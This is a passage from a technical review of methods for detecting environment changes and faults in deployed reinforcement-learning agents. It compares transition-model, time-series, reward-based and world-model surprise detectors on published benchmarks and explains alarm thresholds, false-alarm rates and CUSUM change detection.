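| Danesh and Fern's network | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Variance of PEDM's samples | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

CartPole resembles the hypothetical lander example. The policy corrected even severe faults so well that its reward fell by only 2%, and the pole stayed in familiar positions. The density score therefore missed the faults, but PEDM detected them because the actions no longer had their usual effects. The variance of the samples was a much weaker signal, probably because the five networks often made similar, confident mistakes in abnormal states.

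PEDM detected very small faults, such as a 1% change in mass, no better than chance (AUROC 0.47 to 0.58). Haider and colleagues consider this acceptable because these faults lowered the reward by at most 1%. Slow sensor drift was also hard to detect, with an AUROC of 0.57 on CartPole, because each step adds only a small error.

Another way to judge a transition is to estimate how probable it was. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) does this with generative networks. An agent that has learned a world model may not need a separate dynamics model.

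### Patterns over several steps

Some faults produce readings that look normal at every step but form an unusual sequence. Nasvytis and colleagues tested this with sensor noise. Before the change, the noise at each step was independent of the noise before it. Afterwards, it followed

*Y*ₜ = 0.95 *Y*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where εₜ is a new random value. An error in one direction therefore tended to persist for many steps, much as a smudge on a lens distorts one picture after another. The agent had trained with noise throughout, and the researchers intended to change only its pattern and not its strength.

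Their monitor, DEXTER, examines the last ten values of each state variable. Standard software calculates 794 statistics for each variable, including the highest value, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores the statistics. It is a collection of random decision trees that keep splitting the nominal data at random values. An unusual point tends to end up alone after only a few splits, while a typical point needs many. DEXTER has one forest per variable, and its score is the average over all *m* variables:

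*A*ₜ = (1/*m*) Σ *IF*ⱼ(statistics of variable *j* over the last ten steps).

DEXTER detected the correlated noise much better than PEDM in most tests. In a minimal test where the observation was only noise, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.89 and PEDM's was 0.51. But on nine of ten severe faults of the kind Haider and colleagues introduced, PEDM scored at least 0.90 and DEXTER scored only 0.55 to 0.71. Such faults disrupt individual transitions, and DEXTER does not use the actions. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

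DEXTER's AUROC for slight faults, with changes of about 1%, was 0.71 to 0.76, mostly higher than for severe versions of the same faults. One possible reason is that its anomaly score rises during an episode even when nothing has changed. Steps after a fault come later than the normal steps from the same episode, so this rise could look like successful detection.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replace the 794 statistics with two. One is the average of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value, *x*ₜ, is to the other values in the window:

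*k*ₜ = *s* · exp(−Σ (*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋ᵢ)² / σ²),

where the sum covers the previous nine steps and *s* and σ are settings. The value of *k*ₜ falls when the latest reading differs from its predecessors. The average responds to a lasting shift in level, and the similarity responds to changes in the short-term pattern. As in DEXTER, an isolation forest scores the statistics of each variable, and the monitor averages the results.

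DEEDEE can run during an episode, starting at the tenth step, because its algorithm uses only a rolling window of ten steps, including for its similarity measure. It uses the training data through its isolation forests. The paper's abstract describes the method differently, with an "episode-wise mean" and a similarity to a summary of the training data, which would suggest that the monitor has to wait for the end of an episode.

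The table shows some of Aljaafari and colleagues' AUROC results. The noise tests use medium-strength noise. "One-step" noise depends on the previous step's noise, and "two-step" noise depends on the noise two steps earlier.

| Change | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, one-step sensor noise | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Reacher, one-step sensor noise | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Reacher, two-step sensor noise | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
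| Reacher, severe scaling of actions | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Reacher, severe push on the arm | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

PEDM beat DEEDEE on four of the five severe Reacher faults. The paper states that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests of correlated sensor noise, but its results show one exception, strong one-step noise on Reacher (0.82 against 0.87).

DEEDEE detects correlated noise even though neither of its statistics measures correlation directly, and Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why. The average may reflect correlation indirectly. Independent errors largely cancel out over ten steps, so their average varies only 0.32 times as much as a single error. If the noise has the same overall strength but follows the formula above, the average varies 0.92 times as much as a single error. Consistent with this, a version of DEEDEE that used only the average still scored 0.80 or more in every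 CartPole test with sensor noise.

The paper claims that DEEDEE needs about 600 times less computation, but the timings it reports are only for training. Training took about 2.17 seconds for DEEDEE, 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER, which makes DEEDEE roughly 550 times faster to train than DEXTER and 110 times faster than PEDM. These figures don't show how much computation a monitor needs while the agent is running. PEDM is probably fast enough for most robots, since Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew measured 222 microseconds per transition. DEEDEE also takes extra preparation, because engineers have to tune σ on further episodes.

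DEEDEE and DEXTER score each variable separately, so they can miss a fault that shows only in the relation between variables. Suppose a lander's tilt and sideways speed both stay within their usual patterns, but the lander now drifts left when it should drift right. No single forest receives both readings, so none can compare them. Averaging across variables can also hide a fault that affects only one of many variables.

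### Falling reward

An anomaly score can show that something is unusual, but not whether it harms the agent's performance. For example, a monitor that checks observations may raise an alarm over a repainted door even if the agent still reaches its goal. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, propose monitoring the reward instead. The reward measures harm directly, to the extent that the engineers defined it correctly, and the method needs neither a model of the environment nor access to the policy.

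A plain average of the rewards can be a poor test, because rewards vary much more at some points in an episode than at others. On HalfCheetah, they are also correlated over hundreds of steps. Greenberg and Mannor therefore treat the rewards in an episode as one list, *X*, estimate its covariance matrix Σ from earlier episodes, and calculate

*S* = **1**ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *X*,

where **1** is a list of ones. The monitor raises an alarm when *S* is too low. If rewards at different steps are independent, this simply divides each reward by its variance before adding them up.

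Suppose an episode has two steps, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a fault lowers both rewards by 1. The plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the drop is only 0.2 standard deviations. The weights in *S* are 1 and 0.01. The weighted sum falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of about 1, so the drop is about 1 standard deviation, five times as large as for the plain sum. Greenberg and Mannor prove that if the rewards follow a normal distribution and all fall by the same amount, no test with the same false alarm rate detects the drop more often than a test based on *S*.

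The method was tested on HalfCheetah, a simulated humanoid, and Pendulum (a task of holding a pole upright), with a 5% chance of a false alarm allowed per 30 or 50 episodes, depending on the task. One experiment increased the control cost, the part of the reward that penalises large actions. The weighted tests detected every increase, usually within a few episodes, whereas the plain average missed even a tripled control cost on Pendulum. A frozen policy acts the same way whatever the penalty, so observations and transitions would not have revealed this change.

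The test can fail when a fault raises some rewards and lowers others. Lengthening the pendulum's pole slightly increased the rewards with the largest weights, which hid the decrease in other rewards. Running a plain average and two other tests in parallel gave reasonable results in every case but was somewhat less sensitive.

Reward is often a late signal because it reflects the consequences of a fault. In the invented lander example, the prediction error rises at the first weak burn, but the reward may not fall noticeably until the lander is descending too fast. The delay is longer when the agent is rewarded only at the goal, as in the key-and-door task. Greenberg and Mannor's test can raise an alarm before an episode ends, but a 10% increase in control cost on HalfCheetah was detectable only over a window of 50 episodes, or 50,000 steps.

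After deployment, there may be no reward to monitor. A simulator can calculate the exact distance between an object and its target, but a robot in a warehouse may have no sensor that measures it. In other tasks, a person has to judge the result, perhaps days later. Where rewards are available, the method also needs a record of normal ones. Greenberg and Mannor used 3,000 to 10,000 episodes for this, though 300 gave reasonable results on HalfCheetah. Haider and colleagues also point out that the environment could in theory change drastically without affecting the reward.

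### Why the policy's confidence is a poor substitute

A policy's own confidence would be a convenient signal, because it requires no extra model and no reward. The usual measure is entropy,

*H* = −Σ π(*a* | *o*) log π(*a* | *o*),

which is low when one action has almost all the probability. If the lander's policy gives the main engine 97% and each of the other three actions 1%, the entropy is 0.17. An even split gives 1.39.

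Entropy measures how undecided the policy is between actions, not how unfamiliar the situation is. It can be high under normal conditions when two actions are equally good, and it can stay low after a change. It also doesn't reveal the weak engine, because the policy chooses its action before the fault has any effect, and the policy's entropy is normally low at the velocity that follows.

Little evidence supports entropy-based detection. According to Haider and colleagues, when such a detector was first proposed for reinforcement learning, it was tested only on a grid world with a changed layout and on Lunar Lander with a moved landing site. The detector also requires an agent that estimates a value for each of a limited set of actions. Haider and colleagues could not include it in their comparison because their robots' policies output a single continuous action with no probabilities attached.

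## Can an agent's own world model detect the change?

Some reinforcement learning agents learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next, and train their policy mostly on its predictions. Part of this model keeps running after deployment because the policy takes the model's compressed state as input. The agent usually no longer uses the predictions, but a monitor can compare them with what the agent later observes.

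### What the model predicts at each step

DreamerV2, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns from images. At each step it works with three quantities:

- *x*, the current image
- *h*, the history, a list of numbers that a recurrent network updates from the previous history, state and action
- *z*, the compressed state, which has 32 variables with 32 possible values each

The model estimates *z* twice. Before it receives the image, it predicts *z* from the history alone, which gives the probabilities *p*(*z* | *h*). Because the history includes the latest action, this estimate is a prediction of what that action will do. Once the image arrives, the model estimates *z* again from both the history and the image, which gives *p*(*z* | *h*, *x*). A decoder network can turn *h* and *z* back into an image.

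Training pushes the model to rebuild images and predict rewards accurately, and also to make its two estimates of *z* agree. The KL divergence measures how far they disagree:

KL[*p* ‖ *q*] = Σ *p*(*z*) ln(*p*(*z*)/*q*(*z*)).

Researchers call the divergence between these two estimates Bayesian surprise, or just surprise. In familiar conditions, the history determines most of what the image will show, so surprise is low. A broken lock should raise it, because the model predicts an open door and the image shows a closed one. New colours can raise it too, if the encoder converts the image into an unexpected *z*.

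Zollicoffer and colleagues propose raising an alarm when surprise exceeds a threshold that the model recalculates at every step. A fixed threshold would be simplest, but they argue that choosing one requires some idea of how large the changes will be, which engineers do not have if the changes are unanticipated.

### A threshold that the model calculates

The method runs parts of the model again with an empty history, *h*₀. This gives two more estimates: *p*(*z* | *h*₀), which uses neither history nor image, and *p*(*z* | *h*₀, *x*), which uses the image alone. A step counts as normal if

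KL[*p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*)] ≤ KL[*p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*₀)] − KL[*p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*₀, *x*)].

The left side is the surprise. On the right, ln *p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) appears in both divergences and cancels, which leaves

Σ *p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ln(*p*(*z* | *h*₀, *x*)/*p*(*z* | *h*₀)).

This measures how far the image would move the model towards its final estimate if the model had no history. The surprise measures how far the image moves the model when it does have the history. A step passes if the surprise is no larger than the first measure. Normally the surprise is much smaller, because the model could already predict most of the image from the history.

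Suppose *z* has only two values, "door locked" and "door open", and the current image shows a locked door. The numbers here are invented.

| Information used | Door locked | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| History and image | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Image alone | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The right side is 0.368 − 0.011 = 0.357. If the agent has only walked up to the door, the model might predict from the history that the door is locked with probability 0.8. The surprise is then 0.037, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the agent has just used the correct key, the model might give "locked" a probability of 0.1. The surprise is then 1.76, so the monitor raises an alarm, although the image is the same in both cases.

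The right side can be negative. If the model gave "open" a probability of 0.8 from the image alone, but gave "locked" 0.9 from the image and history together, the right side would be 0.368 − 1.146 = −0.778. The left side is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the monitor would raise an alarm whatever the model had predicted from the history.

### What the derivation proves

The cancellation above is exact, and a negative right side always causes an alarm. But the claim that matters most in practice, that normal steps satisfy the inequality, remains unproved.

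Zollicoffer and colleagues offer a guarantee in an appendix, but it rests on the strong assumptions that training has reduced the surprise to exactly zero and that the model's probabilities match the true ones. The test then passes whenever the right side is at least zero. They state this as a condition, that the image must be informative about *z* even without the history, but do not prove that every normal image meets it. For a small surprise ε above zero, they infer that the right side is at least ε from its being at least zero, which does not follow.

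The paper calls the bound a useful approximation, not a strict guarantee. Unlike an ordinary distance, the KL divergence from *P* to *R* can be larger than the sum of the divergences from *P* to *Q* and from *Q* to *R*. Comparisons between several divergences can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to novelty.

Chance events also break the assumption of zero surprise. Suppose the right key had always worked only half the time. The best prediction from the history would be 50/50, and the surprise in the example would be 0.368, just over the limit of 0.357, so the monitor would raise an alarm in an unchanged world. More generally, when the history helps prediction no more than an empty one, the left side can never be smaller than the right. DreamerV2 adds up the divergences of its 32 variables, so variables that it predicts well can offset a random one, but experiments would have to show how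 often they do.

At the start of an episode the history is empty, so the two sides are equal and the step passes. A margin between them appears only as the history becomes informative. Early in training on the key-and-door task, the surprise exceeded the limit, so the test would have labelled everything as new. As the model learned, the surprise fell below the limit. Engineers can check for this crossover in normal runs before they rely on the method.

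### Results on changed games and robots

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained DreamerV2 agents on the key-and-door task from MiniGrid, four Atari games and four simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite. They then froze each agent and changed its environment. The paper's main text lists 300 episodes per change, but its appendix lists 50,000 steps.

They compared the bound with two other monitors. One was Danesh and Fern's recurrent quantile network, which predicts a range of next observations, trained here on a million normal transitions. The other, PP-MARE, uses the same world model but compares images. It decodes one image from the *z* predicted from history and another from the *z* estimated after the real image arrives, then averages the difference over all *N* pixels:

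(1/*N*) Σ |*x̂*ᵢ(before) − *x̂*ᵢ(after)|.

When the lock is broken, for example, the earlier image should show an open door and the later one a closed door. The researchers tuned the thresholds of both comparison methods to improve their results, but the bound had no threshold to tune.

The table shows selected results. Each cell lists the average delay in steps, counted from when the change becomes observable, followed by the AUROC.

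| Change | KL bound | PP-MARE | Quantile network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door: movements reversed | 0.0 / 0.99 | 0.1 / 0.96 | 2.3 / 0.89 |
| Key and door: lava around the goal | 0.1 / 0.73 | 0.2 / 0.77 | 0.0 / 0.76 |
| Freeway: cars invisible | 0.0 / 0.99 | 2.3 / 0.99 | 2.9 / 0.94 |
| Seaquest: gravity grows stronger | 45.8 / 0.95 | 24.1 / 0.88 | 157.3 / 0.39 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 52.6 / 0.71 | 22.5 / 0.61 | 347.5 / 0.51 |
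| Walker: much higher friction | 5.9 / 0.99 | 2.0 / 0.96 | 13.6 / 0.72 |
| Cartpole: much heavier pole | 49.2 / 0.77 | 43.7 / 0.52 | 5.8 / 0.89 |
| Quadruped: much longer shins | 1.3 / 0.90 | 1.3 / 0.83 | 12.7 / 0.88 |
| Quadruped: much stiffer damping | 112.9 / 0.51 | 52.9 / 0.42 | 103.0 / 0.49 |

The world model's surprise had a higher AUROC than the quantile network on 31 of the 41 changes and tied on two. Most of the exceptions involved sensor noise. Under mild noise, the quantile network scored higher on all four robots, including 0.88 against 0.57 on the two-legged Walker.

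The AUROC figures do not depend on a threshold, so they test only the left side of the inequality. The delays and false alarms test the bound itself. Its false alarm rate was at most 1% in every environment, while the quantile network's averaged 31% on the Atari games and 28% on the robots. The paper records alarms step by step, so these appear to be rates per step, and even 1% of steps can mean many false alarms in a long run.

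On Cartpole, the quantile network raised alarms sooner than the bound after five of six changes, usually within about 6 steps, compared with 20 to 52 for the bound. But its false alarm rate reached 68%. A monitor that fired at random on 68% of steps would, on average, raise an alarm about half a step after any change, so a short delay at that rate is little evidence that the network detected the change.

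No method detected changed damping in the quadruped's joints. The surprise had an AUROC of 0.51 for both the smaller and the larger change, no better than guessing, and the alarms came after 90 and 113 steps on average. The experiments did not measure lost reward, so it is unclear whether this failure mattered. If the robot walked almost as well with stiffer joints, missing the change would have mattered little.

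PP-MARE often raised alarms sooner than the bound, but it usually ranked steps less well. Zollicoffer and colleagues attribute this to averaging over pixels, which ignores whether a difference is important. A slight error across a large background can therefore count for more than a missing key, which covers few pixels. In a separate test with lava, no threshold on reconstruction error separated normal steps from changed ones.

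The bound also ran about 510 times faster than the quantile network on Atari and 1,340 times faster on the robots, mainly because the network scores every observation variable separately. These tests used images, which have many variables, so they probably overstate the world model's speed advantage.

### New to the agent or new to the world

A world model learns from the places its policy visits. As the policy improves, it settles on a few rewarding routes, and the model gets less training data from elsewhere. Zollicoffer and colleagues examined this effect in the key-and-door task by making the goal fake, so that reaching its square no longer completed the task. They counted only transitions involving that square as truly novel.

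The bound's accuracy was only 0.49, compared with 0.46 for PP-MARE and 0.21 for the quantile network. Many of the bound's alarms came from views of the doorway instead of the goal. In training, the agent had always started on the left and headed right, so it had no reason to look back at the door from the far side. With the goal disabled, it stayed in the room longer and saw the door from that side. When the researchers trained an agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 0.91.

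The door had not changed, but the agent's view of it from the far side was new. Whether the alarm was false depends on what the operator wants to know. An engineer looking for a broken part would call it false, but someone deciding whether to trust the frozen policy might not, because the policy had been trained as little from that side as the world model had. Zollicoffer and colleagues leave the definition of a false alarm open.

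Wider exploration reduces this kind of alarm, but the improvement from 0.49 to 0.91 came from training in the same region that had caused the problem. In a larger environment, engineers would have to guess which unvisited places the agent might reach after a change. The paper acknowledges that this preparation conflicts with its assumption that novelties cannot be anticipated.

### Forecasts several steps ahead

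Surprise compares a single step's prediction with the result. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, use longer forecasts and propose an emergency stop when they fail. Their agents use DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. At each step, the world model and the policy together generate the next 16 states and actions, and the decoder converts the states into predicted observations. Once those 16 steps have passed, the monitor calculates

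*e*ₜ = (1/16) Σ |*x̂*ₜ₊ᵢ − *x*ₜ₊ᵢ|,

where *x* now stands for sensor readings as well as images. It calculates the error in predicted reward in the same way.

The first forecasts the monitor checks after a change were made almost 16 steps earlier and cover only a few changed steps, so the error tends to build up over the window instead of jumping. But the window also gives small errors time to grow until they are visible.

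When Domberg and Schildbach raised gravity by 50% for the simulated Walker, it dropped to its knees, and the prediction error peaked each time it tried to stand and fell again. In a test with images, they pushed the spacecraft in Lunar Lander sideways, and the difference between the predicted and actual images showed where the unexpected movement occurred. They also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick. The error peaked clearly, even though the model had trained in simulation and its ordinary errors were larger on the real drone. The blow was a one-off anomaly, so this test does not show how the monitor responds to a lasting fault.

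Their test with a simulated arm shows why choosing a threshold is difficult. The arm had picked up a ball and was holding it in place, with an average error of about 0.4, when they tripled the gear ratio of its elbow. The error rose to about 1.0, but it had reached about 1.5 earlier, when the healthy arm was picking up the ball. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would have stopped the arm during a normal grasp. Mittag and colleagues' correction for the time step might avoid this.

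Other changes left the average error within its normal noise even though individual readings had clearly gone wrong. In the elbow test, the discrepancy was largest in the elbow's rotation speed and almost absent at the arm's base. Domberg and Schildbach suggest monitoring single readings or small groups of them.

They also caution that the error does not measure danger. A car can easily correct an error in its forward speed, but a sideways error may put it into a wall. The monitor would need knowledge of the task to judge which error matters more. Their demonstrations plot the errors without reporting detection or false alarm rates, so they show that the signal exists but give little evidence of how reliable a stop based on it would be.

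Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, add an explicit rule that raises an alarm and starts retraining when the observation error or the reward error moves more than three standard deviations from its running average. The observation error rose sharply as soon as they moved a policy from simulation to a real model car. Later, they put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce friction. The reward fell by around 20% as the car slipped and spun in corners, but the average observation error barely changed. The error in the car's rotation speed peaked, but averaging over all readings hid it.

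### Do the results hold for newer world models?

Zollicoffer and colleagues repeated their Freeway tests with IRIS, a world model that uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The AUROC fell from at least 0.98 with DreamerV2 to between 0.68 and 0.88, and the average delay rose from almost nothing to between 3 and 13 steps. IRIS has no single history vector to empty, so the researchers had to use a different version of the inequality. The weaker results may come from that version or from IRIS itself, which had trained too little on some parts of the game.

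DIAMOND, a diffusion model, generates the next image directly and has no compressed state *z*, so the bound cannot be applied to it. The researchers instead used PP-MARE, which again requires a threshold. PP-MARE detected all three Freeway changes almost immediately, with an AUROC of about 0.98 and a false alarm rate of at most 1%.

DreamerV3's training doesn't meet the bound's assumptions. Its loss function, as given in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025), stops pushing surprise down once it falls below 1 unit, so even ideal training would not bring it to zero. Surprise is still informative, because it grew in driving and navigation simulators as the researchers added more noise to the agent's sensors, and they used it to decide which sensors to ignore.

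Noise is an easy change to detect. *Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) trained a small DreamerV3 model on a pole-balancing task and added noise to its sensor readings. Reconstruction error separated noisy from clean readings with an AUROC of 0.996, and disagreement among five models reached 0.966. A simple classifier that used only the model's history scored 0.49, about chance. It mostly responded to a fading count of recent steps with high surprise, so it could tell that the model had been wrong for a while but not that an observation was unfamiliar.

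Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, found the opposite for a change in layout. They trained four world models in a first-person maze, then opened a door to a room that had been sealed during training and replayed the same routes. The room's walls had familiar textures. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing frames of the opened room from familiar frames.

| World model | Surprise | Reconstruction error | Learned doubt |
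|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.52 | not available | 0.83 |
| EMERALD | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| OC-STORM | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

Surprise detected the change no better than chance for one model and worse than chance for the other three. Wen and colleagues explain that the familiar walls led to confident predictions, so the new room scored as less unusual than the rest of the maze. Reversing the reconstruction score would have detected this change almost perfectly but failed on Aadithiyan's noisy readings. Engineers cannot know in advance which kind of change to expect.

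These results seem to conflict with the MiniGrid tests, where surprise had an AUROC of 0.94 after empty space replaced the door. Timing may be one reason. Surprise should peak when an opening first comes into view, then fall as the history comes to include it. A test that scores many frames of the same room would therefore include mostly later, predictable frames.

The last column of the table is a score that Wen and colleagues built into the model. An ordinary world model outputs only probabilities for the next state. Theirs also outputs a total amount of evidence, *S*, and defines doubt as

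*u* = 2/(2 + *S*).

With *S* = 198 the doubt is 0.01, and with *S* = 2 it is 0.5, even if the evidence favours the same next state in both cases. During training, a penalty pushes *S* towards zero, and only transitions the agent has experienced keep it high. An unfamiliar combination of state and action should therefore have little evidence and high doubt.

Doubt needs no extra parameters, but engineers have to train the world model with it from the start. Applying the same formula to an unmodified model gave an AUROC of 0.24 to 0.75. Doubt can also miss changes that surprise detects, because by design a new observation can lower doubt but never raise it. If a familiar key fails in a familiar lock, the state, the action and the resulting image are all well known, so doubt would probably stay low when surprise is highest. The two scores therefore seem complementary. Wen and colleagues tested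 a repainted room and an opened room, where unfamiliarity is the right thing to measure.

Disagreement among several models is a less reliable sign of error in long forecasts. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that Dreamer's imagined sequences drift towards states that were common in training. The models then agree more, even as their predictions move further from reality. A monitor like Domberg and Schildbach's avoids this problem because it waits to see what happens and measures the forecast's error directly.

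Even the world model's direct prediction error can be a weak signal when rules change. *Tape* (2026) is a benchmark built on cellular automata, grids whose cells change according to simple rules. The one-step error of a DreamerV3-style model rose only from 0.12 to 0.15 when the rules were unfamiliar. A monitor would probably have to average over many steps to distinguish this increase from ordinary variation.

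A large model trained on video has broader experience than a single agent, but its prediction error can still fail to identify physically impossible events. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) tests V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts how a video will continue in compressed form. In the test clips, a ball drops towards either a solid platform or a gap, and then either stops at platform height or keeps falling. Only stopping on the platform and falling through the gap are physically possible. The model's average error depended on the ball's path, not on whether that path was possible. It was higher for stopping in both cases, so a ball that fell through the solid platform scored as less surprising than one that landed on it.

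*LeWorldModel* (2026) reports a better result for a smaller model trained on three simulated tasks. The model's surprise was consistently higher when an object jumped to a random place than in undisturbed runs. But a jump is also an unusual path, so this test would not expose the weakness found in V-JEPA 2.

A model can help locate a fault if it estimates the machine's mechanics as well as predicting its movements. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) tested such a model on a real robotic crane. One network estimates properties such as motor strength from recent movements, and a world model uses that estimate to predict the next state. People operated the crane, but the monitor used their commands as it would a policy's actions.

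If the world model always received the latest estimate, it could adapt to a weakening motor and predict the faulty movement correctly, leaving no error to detect. Beddow and colleagues therefore give it the estimate from normal operation. The monitor raises an alarm if the prediction error is unusual or if the latest estimate has moved away from its normal range. In 240 runs, of which 160 included a collision or a weakened motor, the monitor improved on the strongest alternative by 26% with only outside cameras and by 3% with more precise measurements. With the cameras alone, it identified the failing motor in 88% of cases where the loss of strength was within the range covered in training.

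Such monitors still need thresholds from normal runs. *Dreaming the Unseen* (2026) compares real and predicted compressed states to detect objects that someone has accidentally moved during a robot's task. The robot learned its policy by imitation, but the comparison does not depend on how a policy was trained. The threshold varied sixfold across three tasks: 0.0002 for stacking blocks, 0.0004 for pouring tea and 0.0012 for pressing a button.

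## When should a monitor raise an alarm?

The simplest way to turn an anomaly score into a decision for the operator is to raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms, but it also makes the monitor slower to detect mild changes and more likely to miss them.

AUROC does not help with choosing a threshold, because it measures how well a score ranks steps across all possible thresholds. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues set most thresholds at a high percentile of the scores from normal runs. For PEDM, they used the highest score among normal transitions held out for this purpose. PEDM ranked steps best of the eight detectors, but with this high threshold it was the slowest to raise an alarm.

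### How small error rates add up

Suppose a monitor fires on 1% of normal steps, independently at each step. The probability that a normal episode of 500 steps has no false alarms is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so about 99.3% of these episodes contain at least one. To limit false alarms to 1% of normal episodes, the monitor could fire on only about one normal step in 50,000.

In practice, a monitor's scores on successive steps are rarely independent. A difficult but normal manoeuvre may keep the score high for several steps, so false alarms tend to come in bursts. If a monitor raises false alarms on 1% of steps, always in bursts of ten, a 500-step episode contains half a burst on average. About 39% of episodes then contain a false alarm if the bursts occur independently. The per-step rate alone therefore doesn't determine how often an operator will be interrupted, so engineers have to count the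 episodes that contain false alarms.

Even a low rate per episode can produce mostly false alarms if changes are rare. Suppose one episode in 1,000 contains a change, and a monitor catches 95% of changes and falsely flags 1% of normal episodes. In 100,000 episodes it has these results:

| | Episodes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a change | 100 | 95 |
| Normal | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are correct, or about 9%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag no more than about 0.1% of normal episodes. This problem is harder to see in benchmarks because changes are common in them. In every OOD-RL-Bench test episode with a fault, the fault is present from step 166 of 500 onwards.

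Stopping at every alarm can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. In this example, there are about 10.5 false alarms for each correct one, so stopping every time is worthwhile if catching a change prevents more than 10.5 times the loss caused by a needless stop. That may be true for a drone above a crowd but not for a robot that sorts parcels. The calculation also requires an estimate of how rare changes are, which engineers seldom have for changes they did not anticipate.

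### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A lasting change affects many steps, so a monitor can combine weak evidence from several of them. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total:

*g*(*t*) = max(0, *g*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*) − *v* − *k*).

Here *e*(*t*) is the latest reading, such as a prediction error, and *v* is its normal average. The rule subtracts a small slack, *k*, at every step so that ordinary variation does not build up. The monitor raises an alarm when *g* reaches a threshold.

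Suppose *v* = 1, *k* = 0.5 and the threshold is 5. The table compares a single high reading with a lasting rise, ignoring random noise.

| Step | Single high reading | Total | Lasting rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5.0 |

The single reading of 4 adds 2.5 to the total, but this increase disappears over the next five steps. The lasting rise adds only 0.5 per step but triggers an alarm after 10 steps. CUSUM therefore suits novelties better than one-off anomalies. The slack also sets the smallest rise that CUSUM can detect reliably. If the reading settles at 1.4, it adds less than CUSUM subtracts at each step, so the total keeps returning to zero.

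When the noise is random, CUSUM can have a large advantage over a simple threshold. The next table assumes independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation.

| Alarm rule | Average steps to a false alarm | Average delay after a rise from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading above 4.07 | 940 | 52 |
| CUSUM, threshold 5 | 940 | 10 |
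| Single reading above 5.12 | 52,000 | 1,100 |
| CUSUM, threshold 9 | 52,000 | 18 |

With an average of 940 steps between false alarms, about 40% of 500-step episodes will contain a false alarm. Raising the CUSUM threshold from 5 to 9 reduces this to about 1% and adds only 8 steps to the detection delay. Getting the same reduction with a single-reading rule adds more than 1,000 steps. Adding up evidence doesn't help when the change is very large. For example, if the average reading rises from 1 to 5, the first rule in the table raises an alarm about one step sooner than CUSUM with threshold 5.

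CUSUM can also add up errors in its assumptions. In Mittag and colleagues' tests, the scores of six out of eight detectors tended to rise during normal episodes. With a fixed *v*, CUSUM would count this rise as evidence of a change, so *v* may have to vary with the time step.

Running many CUSUM rules at once creates more chances for a false alarm. Zollicoffer and colleagues followed Danesh and Fern's method, which runs a separate CUSUM rule for each variable in the observation. If 100 independent rules each had a 1% chance of a false alarm per episode, 63% of normal episodes would contain at least one false alarm. Using a separate rule for each variable may have contributed to the high false alarm rates they measured for the quantile network.

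### The shortest possible delay

For some problems, no alarm rule can beat CUSUM. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, compared rules that run for at least γ steps on average before a false alarm (γ here is not the discount factor). He judged each rule by its average delay under the worst possible combination of change time and earlier readings. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that arrives when the total is zero, because a higher total is already closer to the alarm threshold.

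Lorden proved that CUSUM comes close to the shortest worst-case delay when γ is very large. Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (1986). Pollak proposed a less strict criterion, which takes the worst case over the time of the change but not over the earlier readings (*Quickest Change Detection*, 2012).

The optimal version adds up the log-likelihood ratio,

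ln(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)),

where *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the probability densities of a reading *x* before and after the change. The ratio is positive when the reading fits the changed conditions better. In the noisy example, it equals *x* − 1 − 0.5, which is exactly what the CUSUM rule added at each step. That rule is therefore optimal for a rise from 1 to 2, but not for rises of other sizes.

For large γ, the delay is approximately

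ln γ / *I*,

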